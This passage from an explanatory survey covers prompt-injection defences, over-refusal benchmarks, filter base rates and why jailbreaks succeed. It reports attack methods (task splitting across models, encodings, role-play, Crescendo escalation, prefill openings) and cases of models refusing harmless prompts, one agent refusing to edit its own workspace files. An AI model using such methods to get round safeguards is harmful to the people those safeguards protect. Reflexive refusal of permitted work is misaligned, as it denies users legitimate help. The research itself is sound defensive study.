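Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

In the CV example, the developer's prompt allows only assessments that apply the job requirements. Only a recommendation satisfies the candidate's hidden sentence. If the candidate does not meet the requirements, no response satisfies both, and the rule discards the hidden sentence.

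But if the CV contains an instruction that no higher-ranked instruction rules out, such as to write the assessment in French, then the rule, taken literally, requires the model to comply. The same is true of the question about crows in SEP, which a model can answer while still classifying the paragraph's sentiment. A model that followed the hierarchy perfectly could therefore get a poor separation score. Zverev's definition of separation forbids data from instructing the model at all, which is right for a CV. The hierarchy allows lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones, which suits a hiring brief, but the protection then depends on how much the higher-ranked instructions specify.

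### Reserving a channel for data

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) revived the idea of separate fields for instructions and data, and trained a model to treat them differently. The developer submits the prompt and the data separately. Front-end software joins them with reserved tokens and removes anything in the data that imitates those tokens. The model is trained with a modified form of instruction tuning. Some training examples are ordinary, while others have an extra instruction in the data and a target response that ignores it. Chen and colleagues start from a model that has had no instruction tuning, because they regard standard instruction tuning, which rewards following instructions anywhere in the input, as a core cause of the vulnerability.

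To the developer, this looks like a parameterised query, but the model still relies on learned behaviour to make the distinction, and the results differ by type of attack. StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack tested to below 2% on Llama and Mistral models. The rate on Llama fell from 97% to 9% for an attack in which another language model writes and refines the injections, and from 97% to 58% for one that uses the model's own gradients to search for an effective string of tokens. StruQ lowered scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, little or not at all.

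SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, uses preference training. Each training example has an input containing an injection and two responses, one that does the developer's task and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares four kinds of defence and says this family has the best reported balance of safety and usefulness. But the separation these defences teach is tied to the styles of injection in the training data.

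Training a model to resist injected instructions also seems to reduce its usefulness more when the test prompts contain more than one task. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two harmless exam questions into a single prompt. The original Llama-3 model rejected the second question 4% of the time on MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. After StruQ training, it rejected the second question 90% of the time but the first only 6%, and its accuracy on the second fell from 62% to 5%. SecAlign training raised rejection of the second question to 34% on Llama-3 and almost 90% on Mistral.

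Li and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which the attack often comes late in the input. A model can then reduce its training error by treating late text as suspect. Inserting a single term common in attacks, such as "override", into a harmless prompt had a similar effect, raising the refusal rate by up to 50%. AlpacaEval sets one task at a time, so it would not have exposed the problem with second questions.

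In 2025 Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed DefensiveTokens, a lighter method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains only the vectors of a few new tokens, which the application places at the start of the input. The researchers reported protection comparable to retraining the model, with a small loss in quality. A developer can omit the tokens for tasks where security does not matter.

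### Recognising attacks or tracking provenance

A model that does well after such training may be tracking where text comes from or, as Ye and colleagues argue of current models, mostly recognising familiar attacks. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that the usual tests cannot distinguish between the two. The malicious text is always in the less trusted role, in both training and testing, so a model that rejected such text in every role would get a perfect score.

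They separated the two by changing where an instruction appeared in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a training set they built from the published description of the instruction hierarchy. The test prompts gave an assistant a constraint, and a user then asked for something it ruled out. For example, a user asked for specific investment recommendations from a financial assistant that had to decline to give them. In one version, the user's message also contained a sentence telling the model to disregard its constraints. In the other, that sentence came at the end of the system prompt, where the developer is entitled to put it.

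Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% of the time when it came from the developer. After fine-tuning, the figures were 99.8% and 99.2%. Training meant to teach the model a ranking of sources had made it less sensitive to source. The test used only 50 prompts and a reconstruction of OpenAI's data, and a system prompt that contradicts itself has no single correct reading. Even so, the rise from 74% to 99.2% is hard to explain if the training had taught the model to distinguish where text comes from.

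Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks, so that it could not memorise any. Each user message could be read either as an order or as material for the task in the system prompt. In one example, the system prompt was an instruction to classify a question as factual, opinion or hypothetical, and the user message was a question about humans living forever. The target response classified the question instead of answering it. They tested the trained model on attacks, including a set from the online game Tensor Trust in which players had tried to extract a secret prompt. The model withstood 33% of these, up from 4%.

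Swapping the contents of the system and user roles, however, hardly changed the model's output. The model had learned which kinds of task usually appear in a system prompt, and it carried out those tasks whichever role they appeared in. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed this shortcut and raised the score on the extraction attacks to 96%.

A second shortcut then appeared, in which the model favored whatever text came nearest the beginning. When the system prompt began with a few general sentences about being a helpful assistant, the model followed the main instruction after them less reliably, and its accuracy on one type of attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Accuracy also fell when blank tokens replaced those sentences, or when only the position numbers that the model receives with each token were changed. Role probes later revealed a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b. Training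 on more varied examples reduced the model's reliance on this shortcut too, but Wang and colleagues expect such patching to continue indefinitely, since any training set will contain some cue that is easier to learn than the role tag.

### Hierarchy training in 2026

OpenAI's most recent published attempt is designed not to reward shortcuts. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) announced the IH-Challenge dataset on 10 March. Guo and colleagues used it to train a version of GPT-5 Mini by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces those that score well.

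Each task has a simple higher-ranked instruction, such as to output only valid JSON or never to reveal a PIN, a blank lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks whether the answer complies with the instruction. During training, a second model without safety training fills in the blank message, tests it against the current version of the model being trained, and revises it until the attack works or the budget runs out. The attacks therefore get harder to resist as the model improves. Because the underlying tasks are easy, a failure reflects the conflict between instructions rather than the difficulty of the task.

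Some tasks penalise unnecessary caution. For example, if the system prompt gives a password and states that it is not confidential, refusing to reveal it counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. As with Llama-2 on SEP, the model did better on the security measure by becoming less useful.

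Training on the full dataset raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model resisted every attack in OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections, up from 44%. Robustness rose only from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2, and stayed at 86% on one set of conflicts between system and developer messages. Paid testers who could revise failed attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. Science and mathematics scores held steady. In a comparison of chat answers, the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users like its style fell from 46% to 40%.

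These gains extended to kinds of task not in the training data, and the password tests show that the model takes account of what the higher-ranked instruction permits, which is better evidence than a high refusal rate. But these tests change what the higher-ranked message allows, whereas Wang and colleagues moved the same order from one role to another. The tests therefore don't show how much the model relies on the role tag and how much on the style of the text.

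The trained model is also internal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*. OpenAI had already used hierarchy training in GPT-4o mini, Chen and colleagues report, and GPT-5's documentation describes a chain of command among sources. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) nevertheless describes this boundary as brittle in proprietary models, citing evaluations published from 2024 to 2025. In one of these evaluations, a user could override a deployed model's hierarchy by claiming authority or expertise, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). The same paper cites a benchmark on which open models did about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed.

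There is less evidence about agents. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval, one of the broadest earlier tests, gives the model prewritten tool calls and results. In actual use, an agent chooses its own tools, and its choices change what it reads next.

### Giving data its own vectors

Wang and colleagues blamed the shortcuts on the weak signal from the role tags. Training the tags' vectors made little difference, so they put a signal on every token by leaving a gap of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between the system prompt and the user's text. After training on data without attacks, the share of Tensor Trust extraction attacks that Llama-3-8B withstood rose from 33% to 62%. The share rose only from 33% to 37% for attacks meant to make the model grant access, and fell from 90% to 85% on one other set. Performance on ordinary inputs was about the same as with standard training.

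Instructional segment embeddings go further and change the vector of each token. The model learns one extra vector for each role and adds it to the embedding of every token in that role. The word "recommend" would then enter the model as one vector in the developer's prompt and as another in the CV. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, tested this method and proposed an alternative that needs no extra parameters. For a token with embedding e, their model receives

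e if the token is part of an instruction, and R·e if it is part of the data,

where R is a fixed rotation. It splits the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). A rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, so words in the data keep the same relations to one another, and the model can reuse what it learned in pre-training. The front-end software decides which tokens to rotate. No wording in a document can undo the rotation.

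The ASIDE experiments used six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on an ordinary instruction dataset with no attacks in it. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with models that had only delimiters and an explanatory prompt, with little change in usefulness for most models. Segment embeddings gave no consistent improvement in the same tests.

Resistance to attacks improved less evenly. On two benchmarks of indirect injection in text and code, average attack success rates fell from 14.7% to 4.9% and from 15.3% to 8.8%. On the attacks from StruQ's tests, they fell from 45.6% to 28.1% for attack types similar to the training format and from 45% to 36% for others. Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B accounted for most of the gain on the StruQ attacks, and Llama 2 7B did slightly worse on one of the two sets. Against direct attacks by a user, ASIDE lowered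 success rates by about nine points on each of two benchmarks and made little or no difference on two others. These models had no safety training, so the rates are better evidence of the rotation's effect than of how well a finished product would resist attacks.

Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the mark of provenance affects whether a model obeys, a question of cause that the role probes left open. They ran a trained ASIDE model on 1,000 SEP items with a probe in the data, but gave the probe's tokens the unrotated vectors of instructions. With the wording and everything else unchanged, the model carried out nearly twice as many probes, so in this design the mark does affect obedience. Segment embeddings may do less because their mark fades in later layers. With both methods, a linear classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer. In later layers,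 the difference fell to about the level of an ordinary model with segment embeddings, while ASIDE preserved more of it.

ASIDE still relies on training to connect the rotation with the right behaviour, and the rotated text has to influence the answer. It also requires the software to know the role of every token in advance. This is easy in an email program, where messages are always data, but in a general chatbot the user's message may contain both a request and a pasted document. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges with the roles already assigned. They suggest that more rotations could represent more ranks. That would not solve the problem of the hiring brief, because the brief's authority depends on the recruiter's request and not on its rank.

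## Why can harmful intent not be read from a request alone?

Even perfectly tracking the source of every input would not reveal why a user made a request. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a request for historical analysis, an academic discussion of cryptography, or instructions to attack a bank. Vassilev, a NIST researcher who also led the agency's attack taxonomy, calls ambiguity the "Achilles' heel" of guardrails because they generally have to interpret what an input means and what its author wants.

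The model could ask which of the three the user wants, but the answer would not show who the user is. Security staff at a bank may need attack instructions to test their own systems, a student may be curious about all three, and a criminal could learn something from the academic discussion. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) places such requests in a "grey zone". A safety system that examines only the content of such requests will refuse some legitimate users, help some malicious ones, or both.

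A model can partly avoid the problem by judging the answer instead of the asker, for example by explaining the history and theory but leaving out working instructions. Current models seem to draw the line roughly there. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or text to send, that a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. When Jordan rewrote each one as a request for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. This policy limits what an attacker gets without requiring the model to guess intent, but it also denies the bank's security staff the answer they need, and an explanation can still help an attacker.

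### Missed harm and over-refusal

Suppose a filter scores every request for how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. Better training can push the scores of the two groups further apart, but two people who send the same words get the same score, so any threshold blocks both requests or neither.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), the first test built for it, XSTest, has 250 handwritten safe prompts that share surface features with unsafe ones. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. Among the 32 models it tested, those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse harmless prompts more often.

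In August 2026 Jordan ran these and other public tests on six models from three companies. The table below shows the share of prompts that each model refused in its own words. A response counted as a refusal only when two judge models from other companies agreed that it was one. OR-Bench-Hard is a difficult subset of OR-Bench, and FalseReject is a newer test of the same kind. The prompts in the first three tests are harmless, and those in StrongREJECT are harmful.

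| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, including filter blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
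| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

These models now make few mistakes on XSTest but more on the harder tests. Haiku 4.5 refused about three percentage points more of the harmful prompts than Gemini 3 Flash, but it also refused 26 points more of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and 30 points more of those in FalseReject.

Opus 5 has a separate filter that can stop a request before or during the answer, and almost three-quarters of its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard came from this filter. Across all 7,664 prompts that Jordan used, the filter stopped 794, of which 517 carried a harmless label. It also raised the refusal rate on StrongREJECT from 80.8% to 97.1%. (GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks of its own across the whole set, which the table leaves out, so its rates are somewhat too low.)

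These tests need a correct label for every prompt, so someone has to judge from the text whether each one is harmless or harmful. The tests measure how well a model uses the cues in that text. For example, someone who asks how to kill a frozen program uses a violent verb, but no competent reader would take the question for a threat. The question about bank encryption cannot be labelled correctly from its text alone.

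When the text does contain enough to tell a harmless request from a harmful one, a model can reduce both over-refusal and harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, most of them small and now old, and found almost no correlation between the two errors (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both, while Airavata-7B refused 41% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of the harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 30% of the harmful ones.

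Some of these mistakes are crude. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote of being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory. Developers have plenty of room to reduce mistakes like this before they have to trade refusing harmless requests against answering harmful ones. But even though the two error rates are not correlated across models, moving the threshold within a single model still lowers one and raises the other.

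Weidener and colleagues built a test closer to the grey zone. It has 47 sets of three protein-design tasks, worded alike but with different targets. One target in each set is an ordinary human protein, one comes from a dangerous pathogen, and one is a toxin or comes from an organism under the tightest controls. Across 19 models in May 2026, overall refusal rates ran from under 1% to about 95% on identical prompts. To see whether a model's refusals followed the risk, Weidener and colleagues computed

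J = (refusal rate on the riskiest targets) − (refusal rate on the human proteins)

A model that refuses everything has a J score of zero, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest tasks.

A high J still shows only that a model reacts to the topic. The riskiest tasks in the test keep a legitimate research setting, so a model with a perfect score would refuse to help every scientist who works on those organisms. Some models also miss harm when the request is unambiguous. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 further prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no defensive or medical framing. Seven models refused these in all 75 attempts, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once.

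Over-refusal does more harm when a model works as an agent, because a single refusal can end a long task. Weidener and colleagues cite an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task. *1GC-7RC* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents do machine-learning research. In its preliminary trials, Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook files in its own workspace for untrusted outside code and refused to edit them, so those runs produced nothing.

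### What a flag is worth when attackers are rare

Even a very accurate filter gives mostly false alarms if malicious requests are rare enough. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The number of malicious requests is only for illustration, but the 0.5% is realistic, since Wybitul cites a false-refusal rate of around 0.5% for Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filter system.

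The filter then catches 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 malicious requests and wrongly flags 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 others. The share of flags that are correct is

9.9 / (9.9 + 5,000) ≈ 0.2%

or about one in 500. Catching every malicious request would barely change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and 9% of flags would then be correct.

The result depends heavily on how common malicious requests are:

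| Malicious requests per million | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 4,995 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 4,950 | 67% |

The filter is still informative in the first row, where a flag raises the chance that a request is malicious about 200-fold, from 1 in 100,000. Whether that is enough depends on what the provider does with flagged requests. Refusing 5,000 harmless requests in a million to stop ten dangerous ones may be justified if the danger is an epidemic, but the same evidence would not justify closing 5,000 accounts or reporting their owners to the police.

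A provider might get better results by running the filter only on a risky topic, where attackers should be more concentrated. Wybitul estimates that 0.85% of queries to Anthropic's models concern pathogen biology, or 8,500 in a million. If all ten malicious requests were among them and the error rates stayed the same, the filter would raise only about 42 false alarms, and 19% of its flags would be correct.

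But the error rates would probably change, because false alarms cluster on sensitive subjects. In Jordan's tests, the filter on Opus 5 stopped none of the 300 harmless prompts in one easy test, but 17.4% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless prompts that look dangerous. At the higher rate, the same 8,500 queries would produce nearly 1,500 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of flags would be correct. That is close to a worst case, but the average rate over all traffic understates false alarms on risky topics.

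A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates, examines only the flagged requests, and makes independent errors, about 25 false alarms remain and 28% of the remaining flags are correct. If it reads the same ambiguous text and clears only four false alarms in five, 1,000 remain and about 1% of the remaining flags are correct. A human reviewer who sees only the request has the same difficulty. To make different mistakes, the second check needs information that the first did not have, such as what else the account has asked for.

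### Harm assembled from harmless parts

A filter may also face a request that is harmless by any standard and that nobody has disguised, but that contributes to something harmful. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, set out the general argument. They write a forbidden output w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a part that the provider permits and S is the structure that combines them. A user who knows S can ask for each part in a separate conversation and put them together afterwards. The filter checks one part at a time and never sees S. It can make no mistake about any of the parts and still fail to prevent w.

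The provider could forbid the parts, but they are often useful for many other things. At the extreme, every text is made of letters, and a model that could not output letters would be useless. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite extreme. A user who can assemble a forbidden text from single letters already has the text, so the model has added nothing. The danger therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the parts and how much in knowing how to combine them, and they recommend assessing it case by case. (The same paper has formal results on the limits of filters, which concern a different question.)

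*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested an attack that uses two models, a very capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that complies. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one, so the attacker can give the difficult part to the capable model and the easy part to the weaker one.

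Jones and colleagues tested whether models could write a working program with a deliberate security flaw, using 300 combinations of a programming task and a flaw, with GPT-4 as the judge of success. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, because it refused. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in 2% of cases, or about 3% when it did the task in two steps. Together, the two models succeeded in 43%. The increase was smaller for weak models that could already do some of the work. Mistral 7B went from 24% alone to 50% with Claude's help. Success rose with the quality of both models in most combinations, and the models tested are long outdated.

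Claude 3 Opus wrote only ordinary code in the successful attempts. Its refusal training had not failed, and nobody had jailbroken it. A developer who tested only this model, even with the best available jailbreaks, would not have found this way to misuse it.

Later work automates the splitting and applies it to agents. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a language model divides the forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, and the target model answers each one. The test assumes that the attacker could not have done the task without those answers, which addresses Glukhov's worry about letters. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful agent tasks, each split into three to nine subtasks. The split keeps a neutral capability and the details of its target in different subtasks, because neither need look harmful alone. To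 check that every subtask looked harmless in isolation, the researchers ran each one through three safety filters that had not been used to build the benchmark. The filters were not given the original task or the neighbouring subtasks.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026) describes why harmful intent is also difficult to detect by monitoring a whole sequence of requests. Nobody can give the monitor a complete list of harmful intents in advance. An attacker can split a harmful task into pieces, spread them over time and over several tools or agents, and alternate them with unrelated harmless requests. The pieces are also common in legitimate work, so a busy engineer's history may well contain all the pieces of something dangerous.

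An agent working through a divided task typically does some lesser harm, such as stealing credentials, several steps before it completes the last piece. The monitor may therefore be able to intervene before the main harm occurs.

### What context, history and identity add

Providers can use evidence beyond the text of a request. OpenAI says that in cybersecurity, risk also depends on the user, the trust signals around that user and the level of access.

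The easiest evidence of intent to get is what users say about themselves, but dishonest users can say the same things. Weidener and colleagues tested four alternative system prompts on five models, using a sample of their protein-design tasks. Refusal rates changed by at most 7 percentage points on the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points on the other three. Anyone who builds an application on these models can write the system prompt, so such large shifts help honest and dishonest developers alike. A model that ignores what users say about themselves avoids that risk but gives honest users no way to explain themselves. Jordan found a similar pattern in Claude Haiku 4.5, using pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit. The model refused 75% of the requests with a public-spirited purpose and 77% of those with a selfish one.

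An account's history is harder to fake, since it takes time to build and the provider keeps the record. It can also reveal a task divided among several requests, which no single request would show. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI keeps logs for monitoring abuse for 30 days by default, and Google's Vertex AI keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. An attacker can wait out these periods or divide the work among accounts and companies. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the weak models were open ones that an attacker could run privately, so a company might have logged only the harmless half of the task. Some business customers have also arranged for OpenAI to retain nothing, usually for good reasons.

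Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares verifying users' identities with the "know your customer" checks that governments require of banks to combat money laundering. Wybitul proposes that the provider sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what a user must prove to access each. An identity check, which costs under $2 per user, might be enough for moderately risky biology, while the riskiest categories would require a biosafety certificate.

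Companies have begun to do this for cybersecurity. In April 2026 OpenAI added new tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). Users who pass the strictest checks get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on work such as finding software vulnerabilities. Some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate questions. Anthropic has a similar programme with three access levels for professionals whose work its filters interrupt.

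Verifying users gives a provider a fact about who is asking, so it doesn't have to rely only on guesses from the text. People with a bad purpose are also less likely to apply under their own names. But verification does not establish what a person will do with a particular answer. A bank's security engineer can turn criminal, and a provider that has checked her employer's name will then have more reason to trust her harmful requests.

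The checks also somewhat reduce honest users' privacy. Applicants to Anthropic's programme must describe their organisation and security work and let Anthropic retain their data. A company that normally has Anthropic retain no data needs a separate workspace with retention switched on. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A list of who has asked about which pathogens or vulnerabilities would interest an attacker.

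Access is also unequal. Independent researchers can apply to Anthropic only for the Defense Access level, while organisations using its enterprise plan or programming interface can apply for all three levels. Wybitul notes that certificates available only in some countries would shut out qualified scientists elsewhere, and suggests approving these scientists manually in the meantime.

How much these burdens matter depends on which requests require verification. If a provider asks for it only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing, because they can decline and be no worse off. But models already answer the separate parts of a divided task. To stop those requests, a provider would have to ask for identification before answering questions that are harmless from nearly everyone who asks them.

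## Why do disguised inputs get past safeguards?

Many jailbreaks start with a request that almost any model refuses when it is stated plainly. The attacker then changes the request's form or context until the model answers.

### What each disguise hides

Attackers hide the purpose of a request by framing it as part of a story, a role-play or a professional scenario, or by changing its tone. Vassilev notes that very polite or pleading messages contain none of the words that simple filters look for, and that a model becomes more likely to help when the conversation seems cooperative.

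Writing a request in another language, in an encoding or as a picture made of characters hides its wording. The request no longer resembles the ones that a filter was trained to catch or the model was trained to refuse, but the model can still interpret it.

White text in a CV hides a command from the recruiter but not from the model.

A long conversation can hide the user's goal. In the Crescendo attack, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, the user starts with harmless-looking questions and gradually escalates, referring back to the model's replies. Unlike a user who divides a task into harmless parts, this user gets the model to write the forbidden answer itself.

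Automated search produces strings of characters that mean nothing to a person. A program repeatedly changes a string and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Some of these strings are universal jailbreaks. Some also work on other models, so an attacker can run the search on an open-weight model and use the resulting string against a closed one.

When an attacker adds a meaningless string to a harmful request, the request is still there in plain words, as it is in many role-plays. Failing to recognise a harmful request therefore cannot be the only reason safeguards fail.

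### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations, which NIST's taxonomy now uses to classify handwritten jailbreaks.

One is competing objectives. A developer trains a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. For InstructGPT, the last stage of training maximised roughly

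reward − β · (divergence from the earlier model) + γ · (fit to pre-training text)

where the reward comes from the model of human preferences, and β and γ set the weight of the other two terms. Refusals earn credit only through the reward. The other terms preserve older habits, and an attacker can look for inputs on which those habits favour an answer. For example, the attacker can ask the model to open with a phrase of agreement. That instruction is harmless in itself, so the model's training favours following it. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text, so next-token prediction then favours carrying on.

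The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 had learned to read and follow instructions in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. But its safety training probably contained few or no refusals of encoded requests.

Wei and his co-authors tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests and labelled every answer by hand. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. Asking for an agreeable opening raised GPT-4's rate to 22%, while asking for a neutral greeting raised it only to 6%. When the prompt forbade the words that refusals normally contain, GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests, and when those rules were reversed, it answered none. With only 32 requests,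 the first comparison is seven answers against two, which is weak evidence, while the second is eight against none, which is stronger.

Encoding got 34% of requests past GPT-4's safeguards and 38% past Claude's. A combination of several methods got 94% past GPT-4's and 81% past Claude's. For every request, at least one method worked on each model.

Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them. But it also refused a harmless request written in the same role-play style, so it had apparently learned to reject the style itself. This gave it no protection against the other attack methods.

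Wei and colleagues could not inspect these closed models, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis but says the causes are not well enough understood. Researchers still build on both explanations. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies them to models that read images. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that disguises a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because its safety training did not cover the combination.

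Wei and colleagues inferred that whether a model refuses also depends partly on what it has already begun to write. On GPT-4, the encoding attack worked 34% of the time when the request was encoded and the prompt asked for an encoded answer. It worked 9% of the time when only the request was encoded, and 6% when the prompt only asked for an encoded answer. If refusal depended on the request alone, the format of the answer should not matter.

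### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examined this dependence by giving two open-weight models 330 harmful requests each. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B opened with a single stock refusal phrase 96.7% of the time.

The researchers then tested versions of these models without safety training, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When the researchers began each answer with a stock refusal and let the model continue, these rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Even without safety training, a model usually continues a refusal that has already been started, because texts that begin that way usually continue that way. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its visible effect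 by changing only the opening of the answer.

To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models along a harmful answer that already existed. For request x and answer y, they computed at each position k

D(k) = KL( trained(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ untrained(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

where KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted nearly the same words as the untrained one. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer themselves, the trained models' rate of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

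Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training data. People who write example responses either refuse or comply, and it would be unnatural to write one that starts to comply and then refuses. The later stage of training scores only answers that the model produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice in recovering from one.

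Several attacks work because the opening of a response influences what follows. Attackers can use automated search to find strings that make an agreeable opening likely, ask for such an opening directly, or sample repeatedly in case one appears by chance. The influence of the opening also helps explain why safety training is easy to undo. After only six steps of further training on 100 harmful examples, the harmful-answer rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the opening tokens.

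The weakness persists in newer open-weight models. Anyone who runs such a model can write the start of its answer directly. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports tests of 23 ways to do this on 50 models from six providers, including recent reasoning models. Every model gave harmful answers, and success rates often exceeded 95%. These results confirm the vulnerability but don't measure how deep the effect of training goes.

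*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens beyond the opening of an answer in three models. At positions 20 to 100 of an unsafe answer, a standard training method suppressed these tokens by an average of 3.3 on the study's scale, and a method that trains in stages suppressed them by 9.0. Standard training therefore has some effect beyond the opening, but developers can make it much stronger.

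Qi and colleagues proposed training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Another method, in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), cut the average success rate of attacks that supply the opening of an answer from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models. The improvement was uneven, with a rate of 5.5% or less on three of the models and therefore an average of at least 46% on the other two. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the decision near the start of the answer, but has the model first write an assessment of the request and then state a decision that governs the rest. This spreads the effect of training across the assessment instead of tying it to a stock phrase.

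### When a model registers harm and answers anyway

A model that continues a harmful answer may have failed to recognize that the request was harmful, or recognized the harm but not refused. To distinguish between these failures, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal vectors at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the answer, which comes at the end of the special tokens that close the user's turn.

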